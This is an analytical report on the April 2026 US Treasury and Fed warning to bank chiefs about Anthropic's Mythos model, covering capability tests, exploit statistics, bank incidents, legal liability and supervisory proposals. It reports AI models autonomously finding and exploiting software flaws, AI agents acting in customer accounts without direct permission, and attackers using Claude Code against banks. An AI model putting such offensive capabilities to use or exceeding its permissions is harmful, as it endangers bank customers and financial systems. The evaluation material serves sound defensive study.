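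The description "less dramatic" may be accurate, since most of the guests were already in town and Solomon described earlier meetings on the same subject. A Treasury secretary would also want people to believe this about a private meeting with the heads of the biggest banks. Three days after the event, Hassett had spoken of a "sense of urgency". The two descriptions are compatible, because officials can arrange a meeting urgently and still hold a calm discussion.

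In the same interview, host Maria Bartiromo asked Bessent whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, and he answered, "You should." Both PYMNTS and the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account* report the exchange. Bessent gave no estimate of the risk. He said that the government and the AI companies were working together, but PYMNTS notes that he mentioned no specific measures by banks or the government.

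Bessent's message had changed by November. Customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts that month, and some withdrew cash. On 22 November, Margaret Brennan of CBS asked him what Americans should prepare for in an age of AI, and whether they should worry about their financial institutions. "No, they shouldn't," he replied, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said banks faced attacks every day and were "by far the most resilient companies in the U.S. economy".

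Bessent's answers differed partly because the questions did. In May Bartiromo asked about thieves getting into personal accounts, and in November Brennan asked about the institutions that hold them. A bank can be sound while criminals still empty some of its customers' accounts. By November some people were also withdrawing cash, and a Treasury secretary who told them to worry could have made the withdrawals worse. The banks may have become safer during seven months of repairs, but Bessent offered no figures or test results to show it. His two answers are therefore poor evidence of whether the risk had fallen.

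He blamed the November trouble on the patches banks were making to their systems because of AI (the transcript has "the SI"). He said a patch could cause a glitch, as had happened at JPMorgan, and compared patching to a vaccine that leaves the arm sore for a day but gives lasting protection.

JPMorgan gave a different explanation. A spokesperson blamed a software bug affecting the bank's on-premises hardware and said there was no evidence that the problem was "cyber-related", according to RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). RadarOnline is a celebrity-news site and not an especially strong source, but it quotes the bank directly. The statement doesn't establish whether a security patch introduced the bug, so Bessent may have been right about the cause. If he was, the outage illustrates a drawback of the advice officials gave in April.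 A bank that uses Mythos to find more flaws has more patches to install, and any of them can interrupt the services it is meant to protect.

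## What tests of Mythos showed about the risk to banks

The public evidence for the officials' warning came out a few hours after the bank chiefs left the Treasury, and nearly all of it came from Anthropic. A technical post by Carlini and colleagues described what Mythos could do. Anthropic's system card gave more detail on some of the same tests and summarised results from outside testers. None of the published examples involved a bank's own computers.

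### Anthropic's results on 7 April

Three tests compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that the public could already use.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes, and partial control in 29 more attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Cause the worst possible crash in about 1,000 open-source projects | A single crash at level 3 of 5 | Complete control of 10 programs (level 5) |
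| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from general descriptions, with one attempt at each | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result matters most because it tested whether the models could use flaws as well as find them. Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and the next version of Firefox fixed them. Anthropic then gave each model 50 groups of crashes in the old version, with five attempts at each group. To succeed, the model had to copy a secret that the engine should have kept out of reach. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, Mythos succeeded 72% of the time.

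Almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws, so the test mainly measured how reliably Mythos could exploit them. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos still beat the earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. Anthropic also ran the engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so a success in this test was only part of a real break-in.

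In the OSS-Fuzz test, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, compared with 595 for Mythos. Mythos also completely took over ten programs, all of them fully patched. That is a low rate for 7,000 runs, but an attacker may need only one flaw if it is in the right product. Mythos solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic took from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, on all ten tries. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench hard enough to be informative.

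### Old flaws in well-tested software

A model can do well on known flaws by remembering published solutions, so Carlini and colleagues put more weight on zero-days. They gave Mythos a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

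The oldest flaw found in the tests was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. An attacker could have used it to crash machines remotely, but OpenBSD's developers had patched it by the time of the announcement. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, was more serious because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. Mythos found it and wrote the exploit without human help after the initial request.

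Mythos had less success with Linux. It found many flaws in the core of the system, some of which an outsider could trigger, but the system's layers of defence stopped it from turning any of them into a successful attack from outside, even after several thousand scans. Mythos did write nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws to let an ordinary user already on a machine take it over.

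Outsiders could check little of this in April. Because almost all of the flaws were still unpatched, Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them. The researchers acknowledge that a fingerprint is not evidence of what a report contains. The claim of thousands of serious flaws also rested partly on extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of them.

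### The browser flaw and the bank customer

Only one of the published examples mentions banking. Mythos found flaws in several browsers and combined them into exploits on its own, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. In one case, the resulting exploit let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Browsers are supposed to prevent this when a customer is logged in to a bank in one tab and opens a hostile site in another.

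The bank could do little about such an attack, since only the browser's maker can fix the flaw. The thief would see what that customer could see. Attacks on many customers could lead to a great deal of fraud, but the bank's payment systems would keep working. The example is stronger evidence for Bessent's remark in May that Americans should worry about their accounts than for fears about the financial system.

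A different browser exploit, which staff also helped to build, may matter more to a bank. Anyone who visited a web page containing the exploit would give the attacker access to the core of their computer's operating system. If the visitor worked at a bank, the attacker would have a foothold there.

### From common software to a bank

Banks use the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos found flaws, so some of those flaws probably existed in banks' systems. Whether someone could use them in a serious attack on a bank depends on several things that Anthropic's tests did not measure.

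Banks write some of their own software, and iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that they rely on decades-old systems that may be especially exposed. Mythos could reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs, and it found ways to log in to some web applications without a password or a second security code. These skills would be useful for attacking a bank, but Anthropic did not name the applications, and an outsider usually has no copy of a bank's internal programs to study.

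According to the system card, Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. The simulated networks lacked the defensive tools that real ones often have, whereas a large bank has people and software watching for intruders. The testers concluded only that Mythos could attack small companies with weak security. Mythos failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

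The danger from n-days depends on how fast banks install patches. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The security company Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43. That figure isn't specific to banks, which may patch faster. If banks take about that long, an attacker with a model like Mythos would have weeks to exploit each newly published flaw.

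Anthropic counted flaws, but not how many banks depended on each affected program. The New York Fed economists' simulation suggests that the number of dependent banks could determine whether an attack stays local. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, later warned G20 finance ministers in a letter that AI could undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*. An attacker with a foothold in a widely used product would still have to reach the computers that move money and disrupt them for long enough to matter.

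### Whether a warning was premature

A bank chief could reasonably have objected that none of this evidence was about banks. A serious attack would require steps that the tests had not covered, and each of those steps made it less likely. The most striking claims came from the company that built Mythos, which was withholding most of the details. A warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair can also frighten depositors and lead to hurried, disruptive patching.

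Some security specialists were still unconvinced months later. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro said in July, "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets," according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The US government's list of exploited flaws had not grown faster that year, even though companies were finding far more flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) concluded that AI's effect so far had been "real but modest" and that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

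The case for warning banks in April is that exploitation figures can rise only after attackers have the tools, so a bank that waits for those figures to rise has lost its chance to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also reached a level similar to that of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI, like Anthropic, attributed these abilities to general improvements in AI models.

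Models that anyone can download are also a concern, because no company can cut off a criminal who has a copy. In 2025, AISI found that these models trailed the best ones in cyber skill by six to ten months. It has since found a smaller gap, but cautioned that they might take longer to match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's evidence was enough to justify the general precautions that officials reportedly advised. Ordering banks to take systems offline, or telling the public that an attack was likely, would have required stronger evidence.

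### Later tests of Mythos and newer models

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave the first detailed results from outside Anthropic. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

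These results support Anthropic's main claim, but the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Mythos also failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, although it got stuck on the office computers rather than the machinery. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

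AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

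This is much closer to the conditions an attacker would face at a bank, but large differences remained. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists many of them. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions, and one set of Windows defences was off. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

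*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found limits. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The December results bear out the warning about similar models. Within eight months, two models from a different company had done in a test what AISI couldn't say Mythos would be able to do, except for getting past active defenders. The results don't show that Mythos itself could have broken into a well-protected network in April.

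### Flaws found, exploited and repaired

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck manager attributed most of what the firm was seeing to AI, but the company credited Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws. Better record-keeping and the addition of old cases also contributed to the increase, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

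Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, such as WordPress plugins, which is not central to a bank's operations.

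The share was still about 1.4% in November, but of a much larger total. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list during the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). If that count is comparable with Garrity's, the pace more than doubled, from about 80 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month afterwards. The number of flaws that banks must fix quickly may therefore have risen sharply even though the percentage held steady. Attackers were also moving faster, as the median time from publication of a flaw to evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

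Maintainers have not patched the flaws Anthropic found as fast as it has reported them. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to its count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting a patch also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

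Those figures are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that they may include false alarms. VulnCheck also found many discrepancies in the data Anthropic has published on its findings. The backlog inside banks could be larger or smaller than the public one.

### Attacks on banks since April

No public report appears to document an AI-enabled break-in at a US bank since the April meeting. This is weak evidence that none happened, because banks must tell their regulators about serious incidents but may say little in public, and investigators can't always tell whether an intruder used AI. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) reports that the American online lender Best Egg disclosed a theft of customers' identity details and loan repayment account numbers on 24 November. The article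 does not connect the theft with AI.

AI-assisted criminals have reached American bank customers by other routes. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports that one attacker used AI agents to break into companies' websites and obtained the details of more than 600,000 valid payment cards from two companies. About 79% of the cards belonged to Americans. In the cases investigators examined closely, using AI to scan a target for weaknesses cost $25.46 on average.

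US banks have also caught AI agents acting in customers' accounts without direct permission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Крупнейшие банки США готовятся к масштабным кибератакам с использованием ИИ*, a third-hand account of an Axios report. The customers had given these agents their passwords, and the banks had confirmed no losses. The same article quotes Jamie Dimon as saying his estimate of cyber risk had risen tenfold since the arrival of especially powerful models. He had sounded calmer when speaking to analysts in April.

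Banks abroad have fared worse. Between late September and early October, an attacker using AI tools targeted at least nine South Korean banks, according to Mediafax's *Un hacker a atacat cu ajutorul AI cel puțin nouă bănci*, which cites Reuters and the security company CrowdStrike. The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source security-testing program. The breaches under investigation may have exposed the data of thousands of customers, though it is unclear whether all the breaches belonged to the same campaign. In Latin America, AI agents allegedly targeted more than 400 financial organisations and got into some customers' accounts. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that nobody has independently verified the investigators' findings across all the targets.

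The South Korean case is the closest match so far to what the officials feared, because it involved large banks with real defences. The attacker seems to have used tools that were easier to get instead of Mythos. The reported damage was stolen data, and none of these accounts describes an attack that stopped a bank from making payments.

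## The legal effect of a warning without a written record

Bessent and Powell published no rule or order after the 7 April meeting at the Treasury, so the meeting did not change the banks' formal duties. An oral warning can still matter, because courts often judge a company partly by what its leaders knew. If criminals broke into a US bank through a flaw it had failed to patch, shareholders and customers might ask in court what its chief executive had heard at the meeting.

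### What banks already had to do

A 2021 rule adopted by the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) requires banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. It applies only after an incident, so a bank does not have to report hearing about a dangerous new tool. The largest banks must also hold capital against operational losses, including those from fraud, system failures and cyberattacks. The three agencies proposed revising these banks' capital rules in 2026, according to SDBA, a bankers' association.

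A warning is most likely to become an obligation through a bank examination. An examiner who thinks a bank patches too slowly can tell it to improve and later check whether it has. But regulators were narrowing the grounds for such criticism. In June the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, told a House committee that his agency and the OCC were completing a rule to limit formal criticisms to legal violations and the issues that most affect a bank's safety, according to American Banker's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony*. Slow patching could still qualify, but an examiner might have to argue that it does. In a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that cuts to examiners' numbers and powers were leaving banks more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks.

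### Shah's argument

In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah argues that the warning has legal consequences even though officials gave it informally. Without an official account, courts would have to work out those consequences after a breach, from incomplete and second-hand evidence. Shah acknowledges that no court has yet decided how much legal weight such a warning carries.

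Powell's calendar, published by the Federal Reserve, lists seven chief executives, not the five that Shah's post and the first press reports counted. BNY and State Street would therefore face the same questions as the other five banks. Shah also writes that the meeting produced no written record. The calendar does record the time, place and expected guests, but not what anyone said.

Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, confirmed in a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, that Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos and what it meant for cybersecurity. A plaintiff could therefore show from official sources alone that a particular chief executive was due to attend and what the meeting was about, but evidence of what officials advised the banks to do is missing.

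### A breach six months later

Suppose a bank whose chief executive attended the April meeting uses an outside supplier's file-transfer program. In August the supplier releases a patch for a serious flaw, and the bank postpones installing it until the next quarterly update. In early October, criminals use the flaw to steal customers' records.

Shareholders might sue the directors. Six of the seven companies are incorporated in Delaware (State Street is a Massachusetts company), and Delaware law, under the *Caremark* case of 1996, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most serious risks. The state's supreme court applied that duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) to the board of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no system for hearing about food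 safety, and its minutes showed no discussion of it. Directors must also respond to warning signs of serious trouble ("red flags") and may have to pay damages personally if they knowingly ignore them.

In the example, the strength of the shareholders' case depends largely on what the chief executive did after the meeting. If the board's risk committee heard about the warning, asked how long patches took and paid for more staff, the directors have a good defence even though the bank missed one patch. The shareholders' case is better if the chief executive told nobody. They might then sue the chief executive too, since a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that a company's officers share the duty to report red flags.

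Even then, the shareholders would have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. According to the complaint, a board committee had received a briefing on cyber risk and never reported it to the full board. The court did not think this was enough to show bad faith. A general warning from Bessent and Powell would probably not be enough on its own either. Bloomberg's sources described advice to take precautions, and nobody has reported that officials mentioned a particular program.

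The bank's own tests could do the directors more harm. By mid-May a handful of large banks had Mythos and were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). If one of those scans had found the flaw in the file-sending program and the board had seen the result, shareholders would have a far more specific red flag than anything known to have been discussed at the Treasury.

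Investors could also complain about the bank's public filings. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring public companies to describe their material cyber risks and how their boards oversee them. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Shah argues that a briefing from Bessent and Powell is credible, material information. Without a record of the briefing, the bank's lawyers can't easily judge whether its filings are still adequate, and managers can't easily show later that they considered the question.

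The investors in the example would have trouble proving that the bank had hidden the warning, because the press reported it within two days. Anthropic had also published far more about Mythos than the officials are known to have said. The bank would be in a worse position if it had told investors that it patched promptly while its managers were watching a backlog grow. It could protect itself without the government's help by having its lawyers record in April why they had or hadn't changed its filings.

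Shah's third source of liability is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency pursue a hotel company over weak data security after hackers broke in three times. Shah reads the case as covering security that is unreasonable given what a company knows, and argues that a personal warning from two senior officials adds to that knowledge.

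But Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against Wyndham, expressly excludes banks from the agency's authority. Shah doesn't mention the exclusion. The FTC might still reach a subsidiary that isn't a bank, but in this example the theft is from the bank itself. The bank's regulators would handle the case, since they enforce the ban on unfair practices by banks and have separate standards for protecting customers' information. The Fed would be in an unusual position because its chair had helped give the warning.

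Customers can't sue under Section 5, but they could bring negligence claims under state law and argue that a careful bank would have patched faster after 7 April. Shah's concern about the lack of a record is most convincing in these cases. The bank might insist the officials spoke only in general terms, while the customers' lawyers might suggest the officials asked for faster patching. A judge or jury would have to rely on executives' memories and whatever notes the bank kept.

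### What lawyers advised companies to do

Eight days after the meeting, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell published *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), with advice for companies of all kinds. It recommended keeping a complete inventory of devices and programs, employing enough trained people to test and install patches quickly, and checking that the patches were installed. It also advised companies to get suppliers to promise secure development and prompt notice of incidents, and to consider using less software from suppliers that can't show good security. Its other recommendations were to divide networks so that an intruder in one system can't easily reach the rest, and to tune alarms to detect real break-ins.

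"None of these recommended measures is new," the lawyers wrote. If so, the bank in the example was already falling short of good practice when it left a serious flaw for a quarterly update, and the warning only made the delay harder to excuse. The firm took its account of the meeting from news stories, which supports Shah's point that private lawyers were left to interpret the warning themselves. Still, the firm gave sensible advice without an official summary. The memo doesn't discuss directors' liability or the SEC's rule.

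### The proposal for a written summary

Shah wants the Treasury, the bank regulators and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue joint guidance describing in advance what sort of danger justifies a meeting like this one. Officials would need credible evidence that a model is much better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, and that someone has used those skills on software that banks run. They would also have to conclude that ordinary supervision isn't enough. They could still call a meeting in other circumstances.

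The chief executives of systemically important banks, other important financial institutions, and major energy and healthcare organisations would have to attend in person. Officials would then send everyone a written summary by a set deadline. Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, record how it responded and include the findings in its regular review of cyber risks.

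Shah acknowledges that officials may prefer to leave no documents, because lawyers can demand them in lawsuits, other banks may treat them as precedents, and regulators may feel bound by what they wrote last time. Shah replies that officials lost much of the freedom they gain from writing nothing when they held the meeting, because the banks' lawyers are now deciding what it meant without the officials' input.

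Shah would keep the summary confidential under the bank examination privilege, which lets regulators resist handing over their confidential communications with banks. This complicates the rest of the argument, because the privilege belongs to the regulators and a bank generally needs their permission to disclose confidential supervisory information. In the October example, the bank might have a document proving that the officials' advice was general but be unable to show it to the court. The board would still benefit from reading an accurate account.

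A summary that described particular weaknesses could also help attackers if someone stole it. In July the agencies announced that examiners could read banks' most sensitive material on site instead of copying it to agency systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). They also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of discovering a significant breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevented it. A page of general advice like the advice reported in April would need much less protection.

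Guidance may also be too weak for what Shah wants it to do. When the agencies updated their guidance on banks' use of risk models in April, they set no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Shah wants guidance to "require" attendance and reports to boards, but also writes that the proposal wouldn't change any regulated institution's obligations. Those two claims seem incompatible. Bank regulators also can't order the head of a hospital group or an electricity company to attend.

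British and European authorities avoided some of these problems by addressing the whole industry in public. The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the version published by the FCA, they wrote that current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. The EU's financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, followed on 31 July with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which warned that AI could help attackers exploit infrastructure that many firms share. A public statement gives every bank's lawyers the same text. However, the British statement came more than five weeks after the Washington meeting and the European one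 almost four months after it, so they are a better model for a follow-up than for an urgent first warning.

### Banks that were not invited

On 9 April, two days after the Mythos meeting, the Fed's governors met the Community Depository Institutions Advisory Council, a group of community bankers. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Meeting* (2026) runs to 15 pages and doesn't mention Mythos, though it is only a summary and somebody may still have brought it up. The bankers did discuss fraud that uses AI, including convincing forged signatures on cheques and the risk that AI agents would take over customers' accounts. The Fed can evidently keep and publish a detailed record of a conversation with bankers when it wants to.

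The council's members also asked the Fed to use technology against fraud where possible "instead of simply issuing more textual material" such as guidance. They suggested a private database of active scams and subsidies for fraud prevention tools. The request bears on Shah's proposal because it suggests that small banks might not have welcomed another supervisory letter.

No trade group appears to have formally protested that its members were left out of the meeting. Community bankers were more worried about access to the model. On 15 April their main association, ICBA (2026), reported that it had raised their concerns with members of Project Glasswing and was talking to the Treasury and the White House. It had also set up an AI task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, an opinion article in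 American Banker, objected more bluntly that the roughly 50 organisations with access didn't come close to representing the financial system.

Some help reached smaller banks informally. Large banks with Mythos were telling those without it what to prepare for, according to Reuters. Some community bank leaders told ProSight, a financial industry association, that they would rely on big banks and industry groups as "canaries in the coal mine". That may work for flaws in software that large and small banks both use, but it is less useful for programs that only small banks buy, because large banks have no reason to test them.

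Bowman acknowledged in April that "banks of all sizes" were concerned about access to Mythos, and promised that regulators would keep telling them about important risks. At the House hearing on 4 June, Representative Bill Foster said that small banks had not received the same level of cyber defence as large ones, a difference he called "not irrational". He suggested that the government choose a standard set of banking software to defend first, and that banks using other products accept a lower priority. American Banker reported that regulators mostly declined to say which banks had Mythos. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said he was concerned about a "cyber moat", real or perceived, around the largest banks, and wanted to focus on the companies that serve smaller ones.

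Gould's answer suits the way small banks work. Of the 961 banks the OCC supervises, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets (OCC, 2026), and many small banks depend on outside companies for their technology. One examination of such a company could therefore help many banks at once. PYMNTS's *OCC Aims to Relax Regulations Covering Community Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC was also simplifying technology and cybersecurity examinations at the community banks themselves. The OCC expected this to make the examinations more effective, but simpler examinations could also make examiners less likely to notice that a supplier's patch had gone uninstalled for weeks.

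In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help community banks get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models. ICBA welcomed the order, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. In a later statement to the Senate Banking Committee, ICBA said it hoped the order would lead to "equitable access" to the government's AI security resources.

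## Senator Ricketts's question to Kevin Warsh

Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to replace Powell, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 21 April, two weeks after the Treasury meeting. Warsh had been a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011. As chair, he would lead the Fed, which supervises the largest banks and runs Fedwire. Nearly two hours into the hearing, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked him how he would prepare the Fed for models like Mythos.

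### About a minute on Mythos

Ricketts's turn lasted almost five and a half minutes, according to Rev's time-stamped transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*. He spent more than four of them on inflation, federal spending and the size of the Fed's bond holdings. He then said that Powell and Bessent had recently met the leaders of the largest banks to talk about models such as Mythos that could identify "banking vulnerabilities". That slightly overstated the evidence, since Anthropic had published flaws in software that banks use, but none in a bank's own systems.

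Ricketts asked how Warsh would modernise the Fed's internal risk assessments and its "tabletop, or scenario planning exercises" so that it could anticipate and defend against such risks. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, told Warsh he had about 20 seconds.

"A lot is the short answer," Warsh replied. He added that the pace of change was accelerating, and that AI gave America a huge head start over its competitors but also brought real risks. He said a forward-looking, reform-oriented central bank "needs to be on the front end of ...".

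Warsh promised effort and implied that the Fed should act before an attack. He didn't name a programme, a budget or a deadline, or say whether Bessent and Powell had been right to call in the banks. Neither he nor Ricketts said what was wrong with the Fed's current exercises. Nobody could have covered all that in 20 seconds, so the omissions aren't evidence that he had no plan, but they leave no specific plan that anyone can later hold him to.

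About ten minutes earlier, Warsh had given Senator Katie Britt a fuller argument for preparing in advance. He told her that the Fed deserves some leeway in a crisis, but that its job in normal times is to "buy insurance" so that the next shock does less harm. He was talking about monetary and regulatory policy in general, though rehearsing for a cyberattack would be an inexpensive way to do the same thing.

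Some news coverage made Warsh's answer to Ricketts sound more definite than it was. FedScoop's headline, *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026), summarised his view with the word "proactive", which he did not use in this answer. FedScoop also gave his remark about the pace of change as his "short answer", leaving out "a lot", the only words that directly addressed what he would do. SC Media's *Forward-looking approach in combating AI cyber threats urged by Fed nominee*, based on FedScoop's story, went further and reported that Warsh recommended modernising the Fed's risk assessment and planning. Ricketts had requested this, and Warsh may well have agreed, but he did not repeat the request.

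Ricketts gave the subject little prominence afterwards. His office's press release the next day, *Ricketts to Warsh* (2026), has a headline about getting inflation under control.

### A tabletop exercise, hour by hour

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In scenario planning, which covers a longer period, Fed staff might ask what they would need if, a year from now, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos. In a tabletop exercise, officials and managers talk through their response to an imagined crisis while an organiser tells them about new problems.

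Suppose the Fed holds such an exercise about a supplier whose software prepares outgoing payments for four large banks and 200 smaller ones. Criminals have used an AI model to find a zero-day in the software and locked the supplier out of its servers. Fedwire is working normally, and the banks can receive money through it, but they can't send any apart from a few urgent payments that staff enter by hand.

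| Time | What the players learn | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | The supplier's servers have stopped | The supplier: whether to cut off every customer's connection. Each bank: which payments to send by hand |
| 8 a.m. | Several banks have phoned their examiners | The Fed and the other bank regulators: whether the reports have one cause, and which agency leads |
| 10 a.m. | Investigators have found the flaw | The Treasury: whom to call together, and how much to tell other users of the software |
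| Noon | Banks waiting for money are running short and holding back their own payments | The Fed: how much to lend, and against what security. Each bank: whether to ask |
| 3 p.m. | The supplier has a patch that nobody outside the company has tested | Each bank: whether to install it immediately |
| 5 p.m. | Two of the large banks still can't send | The Fed: whether to keep Fedwire open late. The Fed and the Treasury: what to tell the public |

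The first difficulty is informing the right people. All four large banks could obey the 36-hour reporting rule and still tell the Fed nothing on the first day, though they would probably phone much sooner. The organiser would want to see whether they did, and how long the agencies took to realise that the separate calls concerned the same supplier.

By noon, many banks might be short of cash and need to borrow that afternoon, since the loss of a supplier like this one left much of the industry short in the New York Fed economists' simulation. They would usually turn to the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks that pledge assets as security. Senator Mark Warner wrote to Warsh after the hearing that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 had shown that many banks weren't ready to use it quickly. In *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*, his written answers to the committee's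 Democrats, Warsh replied that he knew of the debates about how supervisors should treat assets pledged in advance and would develop a fuller view with his colleagues. An exercise would make the issue concrete, because a bank that hasn't already pledged its assets may be unable to borrow before the day ends.

The untested patch creates tension between two of the Fed's jobs. As the operator of Fedwire, the Fed wants payments moving again. But it also sets the security requirements for institutions that connect to Fedwire, and a bank that reconnects too early could give the intruders access to the system. A rehearsal would be a good way to find out whether the officials responsible for each job would give a bank different advice.

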